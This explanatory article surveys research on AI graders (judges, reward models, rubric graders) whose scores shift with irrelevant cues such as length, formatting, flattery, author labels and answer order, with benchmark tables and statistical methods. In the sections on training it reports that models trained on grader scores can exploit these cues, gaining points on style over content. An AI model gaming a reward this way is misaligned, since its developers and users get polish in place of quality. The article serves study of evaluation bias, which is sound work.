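# How AI graders respond to irrelevant features of what they grade

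## What AI graders are and what makes information non-diagnostic

An AI grader is a language model, or a model built from one, that scores or ranks answers, usually those written by other AI models. Developers use graders because many requests to chatbots have no answer key. A short program can check a sum but can't judge whether a letter of advice is good, and human readers are slow and expensive. Graders therefore produce the scores in many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models), and leaderboards rank models by those scores. Graders also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards the kind of answer that scored well.

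An AI grader's score should depend on the quality of the answer. Researchers have found that it can also depend on the answer's length, its use of bold type, the name of its supposed author or the reported opinion of other readers. How a grader works partly determines which of these features it can detect.

### Judges, reward models and rubric graders

A judge is a language model that gives its verdict in text. Its prompt contains grading instructions, the user's question and one or two answers, sometimes with a reference solution. The judge returns a score or a choice, often with reasons. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints an influential early example, the prompt for the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It instructs the judge to compare two answers on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and similar qualities, explain the comparison briefly, and then pick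 one or declare a tie. It also instructs the judge to ignore the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names, so its designers already expected all three to cause problems. Three later chat evaluations, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, also rely on judges. Many developers also use judges in training to create preference data, which records which of two answers is better. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that voted on its own answers to open-ended questions to provide feedback for its training.

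A reward model takes in a question and one answer and puts out a single number. Developers usually make one by adding a small layer to a language model, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score. They then train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, where r(A) stands for the score of answer A:

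P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. The formula doesn't distinguish good reasons for a choice from bad ones, so if the preferred answers in the data tended to be longer, giving length a positive weight improves the fit.

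Developers use the finished reward model to pick the best of several answers, to filter data, or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. Reward models and judges overlap. *GRAM* (2025) describes "generative" reward models, in which a language model reads a question and two answers and predicts the label of the better one. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares "generative" and "discriminative" judges, and the discriminative ones are reward models as defined above.

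A rubric grader is a judge that scores an answer against a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the basic method as a weighted sum of the answer's scores on each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version with yes-or-no verdicts, in which some criteria describe things the answer should do and others describe faults. The grader adds the weights of the good points present and the faults avoided, then divides by the total weight to get a reward between 0 and 1. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for stating the dose and 2 for not telling the patient to stop an existing treatment. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but omits the dose earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

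In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models wrote 7 to 20 rubric items per question from reference answers in medicine and science, and the resulting scores were used to train smaller models. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on training research agents, allows half marks and argues that concrete items leave less room for a judge's biases. That is plausible, though a language model still reads the whole answer before it marks each item. Benchmarks also use rubrics. In *BenGER* (2026), which tests legal reasoning in German law, the grader sees the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, always in that order, and is not told who wrote the candidate's solution.

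### When a cue carries no evidence

Call anything in an answer or its surroundings that might move the score a cue. A cue is non-diagnostic when, once the rest of the evidence is known, it leaves the probability that the answer is good unchanged:

P(good | rest of the evidence, cue) = P(good | rest of the evidence)

The condition "once the rest is known" matters most, because a cue that is informative to someone who has not read the answer can be worthless to someone who has. In some large pool of answers, the long ones may well be better on average, so someone who knew only the word count would be right to bet on length. But a grader has the text. If the question is which of 0.9 and 0.11 is larger, and the answer is "0.9", the answer is correct, and adding forty words around it does not make it more correct.

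Psychologists have used the term "non-diagnostic" in research on what Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) called the dilution effect. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) recount in *Accountability* that participants had to predict a student's grade average. Those told only that the student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week made strong predictions. Others also received details that a separate group had found irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept. These details diluted the effect of the study hours, so predictions were closer to the middle, sometimes much closer.

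Tetlock and Boettger modelled their procedure for choosing non-diagnostic items on the 1981 study. They asked 45 students to rate each item as pointing to high grades, pointing to low grades or having no value, and kept an item as non-diagnostic only if at least 80% chose "no value". They also checked that the items still seemed irrelevant when presented together, and that raters did not take them as signs of an average student. This careful procedure establishes only what people believe to be irrelevant, because nobody compared the items with students' transcripts.

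In experiments with 160 students, Tetlock and Boettger found that irrelevant information diluted people's predictions more when they expected to justify those predictions to others. The pressure made them use more of the information without making them better at telling which was useful.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the dilution effect. The 1981 explanation was that people judge by resemblance. A student who studies 3 hours a week resembles the typical failing student, and a few irrelevant details weaken the resemblance. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart extended this explanation by arguing that the result depends on which details the experimenter picks, since details typical of the category can eliminate or reverse the effect. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to the rule in ordinary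 conversation that people mention things for a reason.

The dilution effect itself also seems doubtful for the grade task that made it known, though real for some other kinds of judgment. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) repeated that task with 796 people and a preregistered plan, and found no dilution. This is stronger evidence than the 1989 result, which came from groups of ten. However, *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies with 2,535 participants in which irrelevant details made judgments of moral character less extreme. The effect was more consistent for bad characters than for good ones.

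People sometimes show the dilution effect, but that isn't enough reason to expect it in AI graders. Dilution pulls judgments towards the middle, whereas researchers suspect that many of the cues they test on graders, such as length or a confident tone, push scores up. Completely irrelevant information may also have very little effect. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most AI safety judges performed about as well as before when they were given completely irrelevant context along with the prompts they had to classify. The psychology research still provides the concept of non-diagnostic information and the practice of checking that information is irrelevant before measuring its influence.

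### Construct-irrelevant variance

Educational testing has a similar idea. A test is supposed to measure some quality, such as knowledge of chemistry, which testers call the construct. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) uses the term "construct-irrelevant variance" for consistent differences in scores that come from something else. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when poor readers who know their chemistry lose marks because the questions are written in dense prose. It can also make a test too easy, as when the format of a question gives the answer away. Similarly, an AI grader can mark down a correct answer because it is plainly written, or mark up a wrong one because it is polished.

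The word "dependably" matters because random variation in a grader's scores shrinks when one averages ten runs, while a steady preference for bold type remains no matter how many runs one averages.

Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". His example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of what a test should measure if its subject is "mathematical power", a broader quality that American mathematics teachers had written into their standards. The same question arises for the AI grader in Walsh and Ivan (2026), *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*. Their test asks students how they would handle situations such as a quarrel between two leaders of a group project. It is meant to measure collaboration and similar skills, so spelling is irrelevant by design.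 Randomly altering about 30% of the characters in 545 responses lowered the average score only from 3.11 to 2.98 on a five-point scale. In a test of written English, so small a drop would be a serious defect.

A good grader must change its verdict when relevant features change, as well as ignore irrelevant ones. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a thermometer stuck at one reading is completely unaffected by distractions. They had seven AI judges decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When compared at a setting where they kept their verdict after about 94% of the edits that should not have mattered, the judges changed it after only 32% of the edits that should have changed it.

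### Bias and judgment error

A grader can also be wrong without being influenced by an irrelevant cue. To distinguish such errors from bias, Zhou and colleagues divide what a grader takes in into the quality of each answer for the task and everything else, such as style, layout and surrounding text. Ideally, the verdict depends only on quality. A grader is biased if its verdict changes systematically with the other features while quality stays fixed. It makes a judgment error if it misjudges the quality itself because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly.

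Their running example compares a correct answer, "0.9 > 0.11", with three versions of a wrong one. The first is wordy and includes the phrase "detailed examination of the decimal values". The second cites volume 4 of an invented work called *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. The third states 0.11 > 0.9 in bold under the heading "Analysis Summary". If a grader picks one of these, removing the extra wording, citation or formatting and asking again helps identify the cause. A grader that still judges 0.11 to be larger has an arithmetic problem, while one that now answers correctly was swayed by what was removed.

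Earlier benchmarks sometimes confused bias with lack of ability. Zhou and colleagues cite a case in which the wrong answer gives the square root of 36 as 7, "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". Previous work classified a grader's failure to notice this as bias, but it is a failure of arithmetic. The distinction affects the remedy, since a more capable model should make fewer arithmetic errors but may still favor bold type. In practice the two problems probably reinforce each other. A grader that is unsure which decimal is larger has more reason to rely on a citation. If it cannot check the citation, relying on it is not obviously unreasonable, though how far this justification extends is disputed.

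### Where cues come from

Zhou and colleagues sort the twelve biases in their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, by mechanism. Sorting cues by where they appear is more useful to anyone who runs a grader, because a cue's location determines what they can do about it.

- Features inside the answer include its length, layout, citations, confident or cheerful tone, flattery of the user and needless decimal places. Nobody can hide these from a grader without rewriting the answer.
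- Labels attached to the answer tell the grader who supposedly wrote it: a particular model, a human, a member of some group. An operator can usually just delete them. Some labels do sit in the text, like the opening "I am a woman" that Zhou and colleagues put before an answer to test for gender bias.
- Material around the answer includes the order of two answers, a note that 90% of people prefer one of them, or a stray "wait, wait" between them that makes the later answer look like a correction. An operator can control most of this.

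Which irrelevant features can affect a grade also depends on the kind of grader. A reward model that scores one answer at a time isn't given answers in any order, so JudgeBiasBench has no results on position for reward models. The model's input still includes every feature of the answer itself.

### Why small shifts matter

Even a weak cue can change a ranking. If one model's answers deserve a reward 0.2 higher than a rival's, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the better model should win about 55% of comparisons. But if the grader adds 0.3 to the rival's reward for tidy formatting, the better model's share drops to about 47% and the rival ranks above it. Models near the top of a leaderboard often have similar scores, so a small bias is most likely to change the order there.

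Irrelevant features matter more when a grader's scores are used for training, because the model being graded changes in response to them. Common training methods compare several answers from the same model to the same question. When the answers are about equally good, a slight bonus for length or a heading can determine which one the model learns to imitate, and this effect is repeated over many batches. Zhou and colleagues warn that models can come to exploit such patterns instead of improving. Even with a legitimate rubric, training can favor the criteria on which points are easy to earn. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores raised its average from 0.756 to 0.795. The largest gains were on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

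## When an influence on a score counts as a bias

Researchers can measure a grader's sensitivity to bullet points by adding them to an answer, grading it again and seeing whether the score changes. Calling that change a bias also requires a judgment that bullet points should not count. Researchers have defended this judgment by appealing to quality alone, to readers' preferences, to the purpose of the task, or to statistics about a pool of answers. The same grader can meet one of these standards and fail another.

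### Holding quality fixed

Most bias tests rest on invariance: a score should depend only on how well the answer does its task, so changing anything else should leave the score where it was. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave this idea a precise form for machine-learning models in general. Let Z stand for whatever should not matter, and X(z) for the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

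f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

If a program detects whether a review is favorable, for example, replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" should not change its output.

A tester who uses this standard doesn't need to know the correct score, only that both versions deserve the same one. An invariant model is also more reliable when circumstances change. Suppose that answers with headings are better on average in the training data because careful writers used them. A grader that has learned to reward headings will score accurately until careless writers start using them too. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain causal assumptions, the invariant model that does best on the training data remains the best invariant model after such a change. Training a model on a grader's scores can cause this kind of change, since the model may learn to add headings without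 writing more carefully.

But an irrelevant cue can affect features that should count. In another of their examples, a program reads product reviews and predicts how many shoppers will vote each one helpful. The reviewer's enthusiasm is not supposed to count, but an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, and the detail does help shoppers. A strictly invariant program can use only the parts of the text that enthusiasm doesn't affect, so it would have to ignore the extra detail, even though that detail should count.

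### Length as information and length as padding

Graders face the same problem with length. Longer answers often contain more, so one has to separate two effects. Write s(length, content) for the score:

Total effect = s(long, content of the long answer) − s(short, content of the short answer)

Effect with content fixed = s(long, c) − s(short, c), with the same content c in both

Suppose a grader gives 2 points for each useful fact and 0.5 points for every 100 words, whatever the words contain. A 100-word answer with two facts earns 4.5, and a 200-word answer with three facts earns 7. The total effect is 2.5 points, but 2 of them come from the extra fact. If someone pads the short answer to 200 words without adding a useful fact, its score rises by only 0.5. Reporting the full 2.5 points as length bias would overstate the bias fivefold.

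Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built pairs of answers that roughly correspond to the two effects and showed them to five language models from 2024 and 2025. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expansion of the other that added no new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. For the padded pairs, Soumik calculated the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The difference was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) did not favor padding. On the truncated pairs, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So every judge could identify a fuller answer, and three also rewarded filler. One language model wrote all the filler, so it may not resemble the padding people write.

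Real documents rarely differ in only one feature. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality, then asked 51 practicing lawyers to compare them. The better documents tended to be longer. To measure the effect of length, the team regenerated the lower-quality documents to be longer than the better ones, and lawyers judged 300 of these reversed pairs. Assuming that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it, the team estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better documents. Because this share is over half, it implies that the lawyers tended to prefer the worse document when it was longer.

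Yang and colleagues decline to call this effect of length a bias. Good legal work deals with edge cases and fine distinctions, which take up space. The reversed pairs can't establish whether the effect is a bias, because a model that makes a document longer may also add substance to it.

*SciArena* (2025) describes a platform on which researchers compare AI answers to scientific questions. Longer answers tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.141 in a Bradley-Terry model that included length. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the platform's comparisons and added other variables, including how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival. Unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points per standard deviation, while the effect of length fell to −1.2 points, which could easily be due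 to chance. The voters seem to have mostly wanted content, and length was a proxy for it. But the two analyses also differ in other ways, including how they treat citations, so content may not explain the whole change.

Even a careful regression may not isolate a feature's effect with content held fixed. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that length can improve an answer directly, by making it more comprehensive, but is also tied to hedging and flattery. Researchers can't tell from records of which answers people preferred how much of length's influence comes from each. To find out, they have to alter the answers or make strong assumptions.

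### Agreement with readers

All of this assumes that someone can tell when quality has stayed the same. For a story or a letter of advice, the obvious judge is the reader. If readers understand a list more easily than a paragraph, the list is the better answer, and a grader that scores the two equally is wrong. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang write that people care about how a model puts things as well as what it says, even though they introduce a statistical adjustment for style on that site, where visitors vote between anonymous answers. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar site for chatbots with web search, and they add in *Search Arena* that only the person who typed a question knows what they wanted from it.

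In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how often graders agree with human readers. They rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. An ideal grader would choose the rewritten answer about as often as people did, and on the same pairs. The graders they tested contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

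Whether a preference for lists counts as a bias depends on the standard. The graders chose the list version 89.5% of the time, which would be a severe bias under an invariance test. But the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, because people mostly liked the lists too. The judges' preference for flattery is a bias by both standards, since they chose the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time and people chose it only about half the time.

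Readers, however, can also be influenced. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies, including Guiming Chen and colleagues' *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), as suggesting that people may be biased towards "pretty" and more detailed answers. Steyvers and colleagues' *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose AI-written literary passages 13.7 percentage points more often when the passages were falsely labelled as human-written than when the labels were correct, and AI models shifted even more.

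The evidence on citations is the hardest to reconcile with the agreement standard. In about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues checked whether cited web pages supported the claims attached to them. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win votes (coefficient 0.285), but so did answers with more irrelevant ones (0.273). These are correlations, and better answers may have included more citations of both kinds. Still, training a grader to reproduce such votes would do little to teach it to distinguish sources that support a claim from those that don't.

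The researchers who voted in *SciArena* did make that distinction, preferring citations that were relevant and correctly attached. Length was also less strongly associated with their votes (0.141, against 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena). Hou and colleagues found that the same researchers liked a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall. So a grader that agrees with one group of readers will disagree with another. Experts also disagree with each other. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical answers against a shared rubric. The reliability of a single rater was 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 would be perfect, and interviews showed that they differed because their clinical frameworks were incompatible, not because they were careless.

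Collecting more votes helps only if people are swayed by different irrelevant features. Suppose one reader is swayed by length and flattery, and another by length and bold type. The preferences they share are a better guide to quality than either reader's own, because they no longer reflect flattery or bold type, though they still reflect length. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. Under their assumptions, one can recover the features that reflect true quality from several people's judgments, provided that everyone uses all of those features and no irrelevant feature sways everyone. If an irrelevant feature does sway everyone, nothing in the judgments distinguishes it from one that reflects quality. Length is a plausible candidate for such a feature, given how often it turns up in the results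 above.

Human preferences remain useful as a comparison. When Soumik showed people the same content as plain prose and with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists), they chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73–97% of the time. Only two people judged 30 pairs, so the human figure could be off by ten points or more. If it is roughly right, people slightly prefer formatting and those four judges prefer it more strongly. More human votes couldn't settle whether that preference should affect scores at all.

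### What the grade is for

Under a third standard, whether an influence counts as a bias depends on the task. Headings help someone looking up a step in a repair manual but would be out of place in a letter of condolence. Veitch and colleagues similarly say that, under their definition, analysts must judge for their particular use whether a dependence is spurious. Messick's point that mathematical communication can contaminate one test and belong in another applies the same idea to educational testing.

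Readers seem to adjust in this way without being told to. In Search Arena, the link between length and winning was less than half as strong for factual lookups (0.156) as for all questions together (0.334). Someone looking up a date has little use for a long answer. By the same standard, Claude Sonnet 4's slight preference for unpadded answers is a small bias in a test of factual accuracy, where both versions deserve the same mark, but it would be good judgment in a test of summaries.

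The people who run a grader can excuse any result by redefining the task afterwards. They can guard against this by writing down what counts before they test, as the designer of a rubric has to do anyway. The task definition then determines which cues should not affect the score, and an invariance test shows whether they do. This combination is the most workable one available because it uses each standard for what it does best. It also lets human readers judge whether a supposedly harmless edit has made the answer worse.

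### Spurious in which pool of answers?

One might hope to avoid such decisions by letting data settle what is relevant. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if, once the question and the other listed features are known, it says nothing more about an answer's true quality, on average, within a particular pool of answers:

E[quality | question, all listed features] = E[quality | question, all listed features except this one]

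This definition resembles the condition for a non-diagnostic cue, but it also includes the pool and the list of features, and changing either can change whether a feature counts as relevant or spurious. Suppose the long answers in a pool contain more correct facts, and the list includes only length and the number of headings. Length then counts as relevant because it carries information about quality that the number of headings doesn't. Adding the number of correct facts to the list may make length spurious. Even with the original list, length may be unrelated to quality in a pool of new answers from a model trained until it pads everything it writes.

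Whether length is spurious therefore depends on the pool of answers being compared. A pool of human-written answers may be a poor guide to what a model will write after training, which matters when developers try to remove a bias. Lamparth and colleagues also describe the split between spurious and relevant features as a simplification of a continuum, since a feature like length is partly informative. The source of the judgments matters too. They cite work in which a rule of preferring neutral answers to informative ones reproduced 58.0% of people's choices on the relevant part of one dataset, but only 40.8% on the relevant part of another.

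The definition usefully replaces intuition with a claim that someone could check, given good data on quality. But it covers only whether a feature predicts quality, not whether a grader is entitled to use every feature that does.

### Can an author label be evidence?

The note "written by an expert" above an answer looks like a clear case of something a grader should ignore. Yet experts do get more answers right, so a defender of the grader can argue that taking the label into account is simply rational. Suppose expert labels are twice as common on right answers as on wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing the label doubles the odds that the answer is right:

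odds after = odds before × P(label | right) / P(label | wrong)

The label doubles the odds that an answer is right. A grader that can't tell whether the answer is right starts at 50%, or odds of 1:1, and the label moves it to 2:1, or 67%. If the grader has found a serious error and puts the chance at 1%, the odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, which is still only about 2%. An estimate of 99% rises to 99.5%. The label would change a right-or-wrong verdict only if the grader's first estimate was between a third and a half.

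Checking an answer also makes its label weaker evidence. The factor of two describes answers in general, but the relevant factor is the one among answers that look just like the one being graded. If the grader has followed a calculation line by line and found every step correct, the calculation is almost certainly right whoever wrote it, and the label adds almost nothing. A rational grader should therefore rely less on labels when it can check the answer, which gives a way to test the defense. If a label shifts a grader's scores as much on simple arithmetic as on questions it can't check, the grader is not treating the label as evidence in this sense.

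The defense also depends on the labels being informative. In an experiment, researchers may attach labels at random, so they are equally common on right and wrong answers and should not affect the score. The grader usually has no way to detect this, so its reaction could be reasonable given the information in the prompt and still make its grades worse.

If a grader was told to judge the text, the label isn't part of what it was asked to assess, however well the label predicts quality. Including the label in the score can also lead people who use the score to count the same evidence twice. If the grader has already doubled the odds because an expert wrote the answer, giving a score of 67%, someone who sees the same label and doubles the odds again will arrive at 80%.

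Using a cue can be unfair even when the cue is informative. Suppose a label identifying the writer as an expert appears on 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a grader thinks an answer is 50% likely to be right, learning that it has no label should lower that to 43%. The writer of a correct answer then loses marks because other people without the label make more mistakes. If the label gave the writer's sex or race instead of their expertise, many people would reject that reasoning whatever the statistics showed.

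Veitch and colleagues note that when the cue is a protected attribute, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness. Depending on how the data were generated, it implies either that scores have the same distribution in every group, or that they have the same distribution in every group among equally good answers. These two requirements can conflict when answer quality differs between groups, and Veitch and colleagues leave the ethical choice between them open.

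If using authorship is acceptable, the operator can leave the name out of the prompt, get a score for the text alone, and then apply the label with the formula above. If the grader sees the name and gives a single combined score, separating the effects of the text and the label is much harder, because the operator can't tell from that score how much of it is due to the text.

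## How sensitivity is measured

A perturbation test, in which researchers change one cue and have the grader judge again, usually has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers and establish which answer in each pair is better, from human votes, an answer key or, for code, a set of automatic tests.
2. Change one cue, for example by adding a citation to the worse answer.
3. Check that the better answer is still the better one.
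4. Have the grader judge the original pair and the changed pair.
5. Count the verdicts that changed, and note in which direction.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, an early collection of such tests covering twelve biases. Language models made many of the edits, so the researchers could test six judges on hundreds of items without human raters. JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou and colleagues, uses the same method but also tests reward models, and it counts only cases where the verdict was correct before the edit.

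### JudgeBiasBench

Zhou and colleagues took their pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection of chatbot answers with human verdicts on which of two is better. They drew 500 pairs for each of twelve cues. For every cue except length, they left out pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. They then introduced the cues in four ways:

- For seven features of the text (length, citations, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and needless detail), Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, weakening the feature in the better one and adding it to the worse one.
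- For gender and race, they put a sentence such as "I am a woman" before the better answer.
- For context, they added a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, or put "wait, wait, wait" between the answers, with the worse one second.
- For position, they moved the worse answer from second place to first.

A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the 4,500 pairs that contained rewritten text or an identity sentence. Zhou and colleagues kept the 3,004 pairs in which it still chose the answer that people had preferred. The pairs from the other three tests needed no filter and brought the total to 4,504.

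The tests covered eleven judges and seven reward models, none newer than 2025. The reward models were given only the nine filtered tests because the other three require two answers side by side. In the table, the accuracy with cues can be calculated from the two counts of changed verdicts.

| Grader | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Bias sensitivity rate |
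|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judges** | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 81.8% | 384 | 291 | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 78.5% | 444 | 222 | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 79.3% | 476 | 273 | 12.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 80.4% | 78.2% | 437 | 340 | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 65.5% | 766 | 303 | 22.2% |
| Selene-1-Mini | 75.2% | 60.8% | 816 | 168 | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 61.4% | 886 | 416 | 26.9% |
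| JudgeLM-7B | 53.4% | 42.7% | 763 | 279 | 31.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1% | 47.6% | 1,087 | 118 | 35.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 65.6% | 44.5% | 1,149 | 201 | 38.5% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1% | 46.1% | 1,251 | 352 | 42.4% |
| **Reward models** | | | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama | 83.0% | 81.5% | 288 | 243 | 11.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 80.3% | 78.0% | 270 | 200 | 11.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-v0.2 | 79.8% | 70.8% | 499 | 230 | 20.6% |
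| GRM-Llama3-8B | 79.8% | 68.7% | 552 | 220 | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | 83.1% | 68.9% | 588 | 161 | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 80.3% | 67.4% | 614 | 227 | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM | 79.3% | 64.0% | 639 | 182 | 26.6% |

Overall rates range from about 10% to 42%, and a single grader's rate can also vary widely between cues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.7% for needless detail and 22.1% for attractive formatting. The four judges trained specifically for grading (Selene, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus) did worse than the large general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues also used their benchmark to test a method of retraining graders.

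They conclude that high accuracy on clean data does not guarantee robustness. For example, two reward models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama, were equally accurate without cues, but the first had twice the other's bias sensitivity rate. Among the judges, though, accuracy and robustness mostly went together. The four that were right at least 80% of the time all had rates below 13%, and the other seven were all above 22%. Clean accuracy therefore helps predict a judge's robustness but is almost no help in predicting a reward model's, at least within the narrow range of accuracies here.

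### The bias sensitivity rate

The bias sensitivity rate (BSR) is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the cue is added:

BSR = (verdicts right without the cue and wrong with it) / (verdicts right without the cue)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 3,777 correct verdicts on the original pairs. Of these, 384 became wrong when a cue was added, so its rate is 384 / 3,777 = 10.2%. Leaving out verdicts that were wrong from the start helps separate bias from judgment error, because the cue can't have caused errors the grader made without it.

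The rate also leaves out wrong verdicts that turn right. Claude had 291 of those, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Even a grader with no bias can have a sizeable rate. Suppose a judge's verdicts on close calls vary between runs, and it gets 80 of 100 pairs right. It then grades the same pairs again with no cue, and six right verdicts turn wrong while six wrong ones turn right. Its accuracy is unchanged, but its rate is 6 / 80 = 7.5%.

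Ignoring these reverse flips can also change which grader looks better. DeepSeek-R1 has a slightly lower rate than Kimi-K2-Instruct, but the cues reduced its accuracy by 4.9 points, compared with 2.2 for Kimi.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares the two kinds of flip and ignores verdicts that stayed the same. If the cues had no overall effect on accuracy, a flip would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like a tossed coin. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the test calculates

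χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

By chance alone, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. For Claude it is 92² / 675, or 12.5, so chance is a poor explanation for its loss of accuracy.

For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama, 288 verdicts turned wrong and 243 turned right. The formula gives 44² / 531, or 3.6, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 5.6% of the time (p = 0.056). Its rate of 11.4% is therefore weak evidence of a directional bias, but it doesn't show that the model is unbiased either. The total pools nine cues, with rates from 3.6% for citations to 21.1% for race, so it could hide a real bias towards one cue. The model's average score gap between the better and the worse answer also shrank a little, from 9.15 to 8.54.

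McNemar's test can give a significant result even when the cue favors neither answer. Suppose the edits made Claude reverse one verdict in ten at random. Because Claude started with far more right verdicts than wrong ones, about 378 verdicts would change from right to wrong and only 73 from wrong to right. The test would find this difference highly significant.

### Putting the cue on either answer

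Adding the cue to the better answer in one test and to the worse answer in another can show how it affects the grader. If the grader favors answers with the cue, its accuracy rises when the better answer has it and falls when the worse one does. If the cue only makes the grader's judgments less reliable, accuracy falls in both tests.

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured sensitivity using computer code, where automatic tests determine which of two programs works. They left the programs unchanged and added a note calling the first one a refined revision of the other. When the first program was the working one, the note raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small judge, on repaired code from 74.4% to 84.0%. When the first program was faulty, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 67.5%. This pattern is attraction, a shift toward the program described as refined. The figures are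 rough because the model gave a verdict in the required form on only about 44% of inputs.

JudgeBiasBench adds its text features only to the worse answer, so a grader that penalizes a feature will look robust. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reran nine of CALM's tests on seven ordinary judges and eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised the median decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. Claude's low rate for citations in JudgeBiasBench, 3.1%, could therefore mean either that it ignores citations or that it penalizes answers containing them.

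### Noise from repeated runs

Judges sometimes change their verdicts when nothing in the prompt has changed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with its temperature (the randomness setting) at zero. On average, 6.4% of verdicts still flipped. The flips were concentrated in a few close calls, and 80% of the pairs got the same verdict every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports an average flip rate of 13.6% for two small OpenAI judges. Those pairs were deliberately close in quality, and the order of the answers varied between runs, so position may have caused some of the flips.

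Ye and colleagues allowed for this noise by sending each original prompt twice. Their consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same on a plain repetition, and their robustness rate is the share that stay the same after the cue is added. Lukassen and colleagues subtract one from the other to get what they call the excess:

excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

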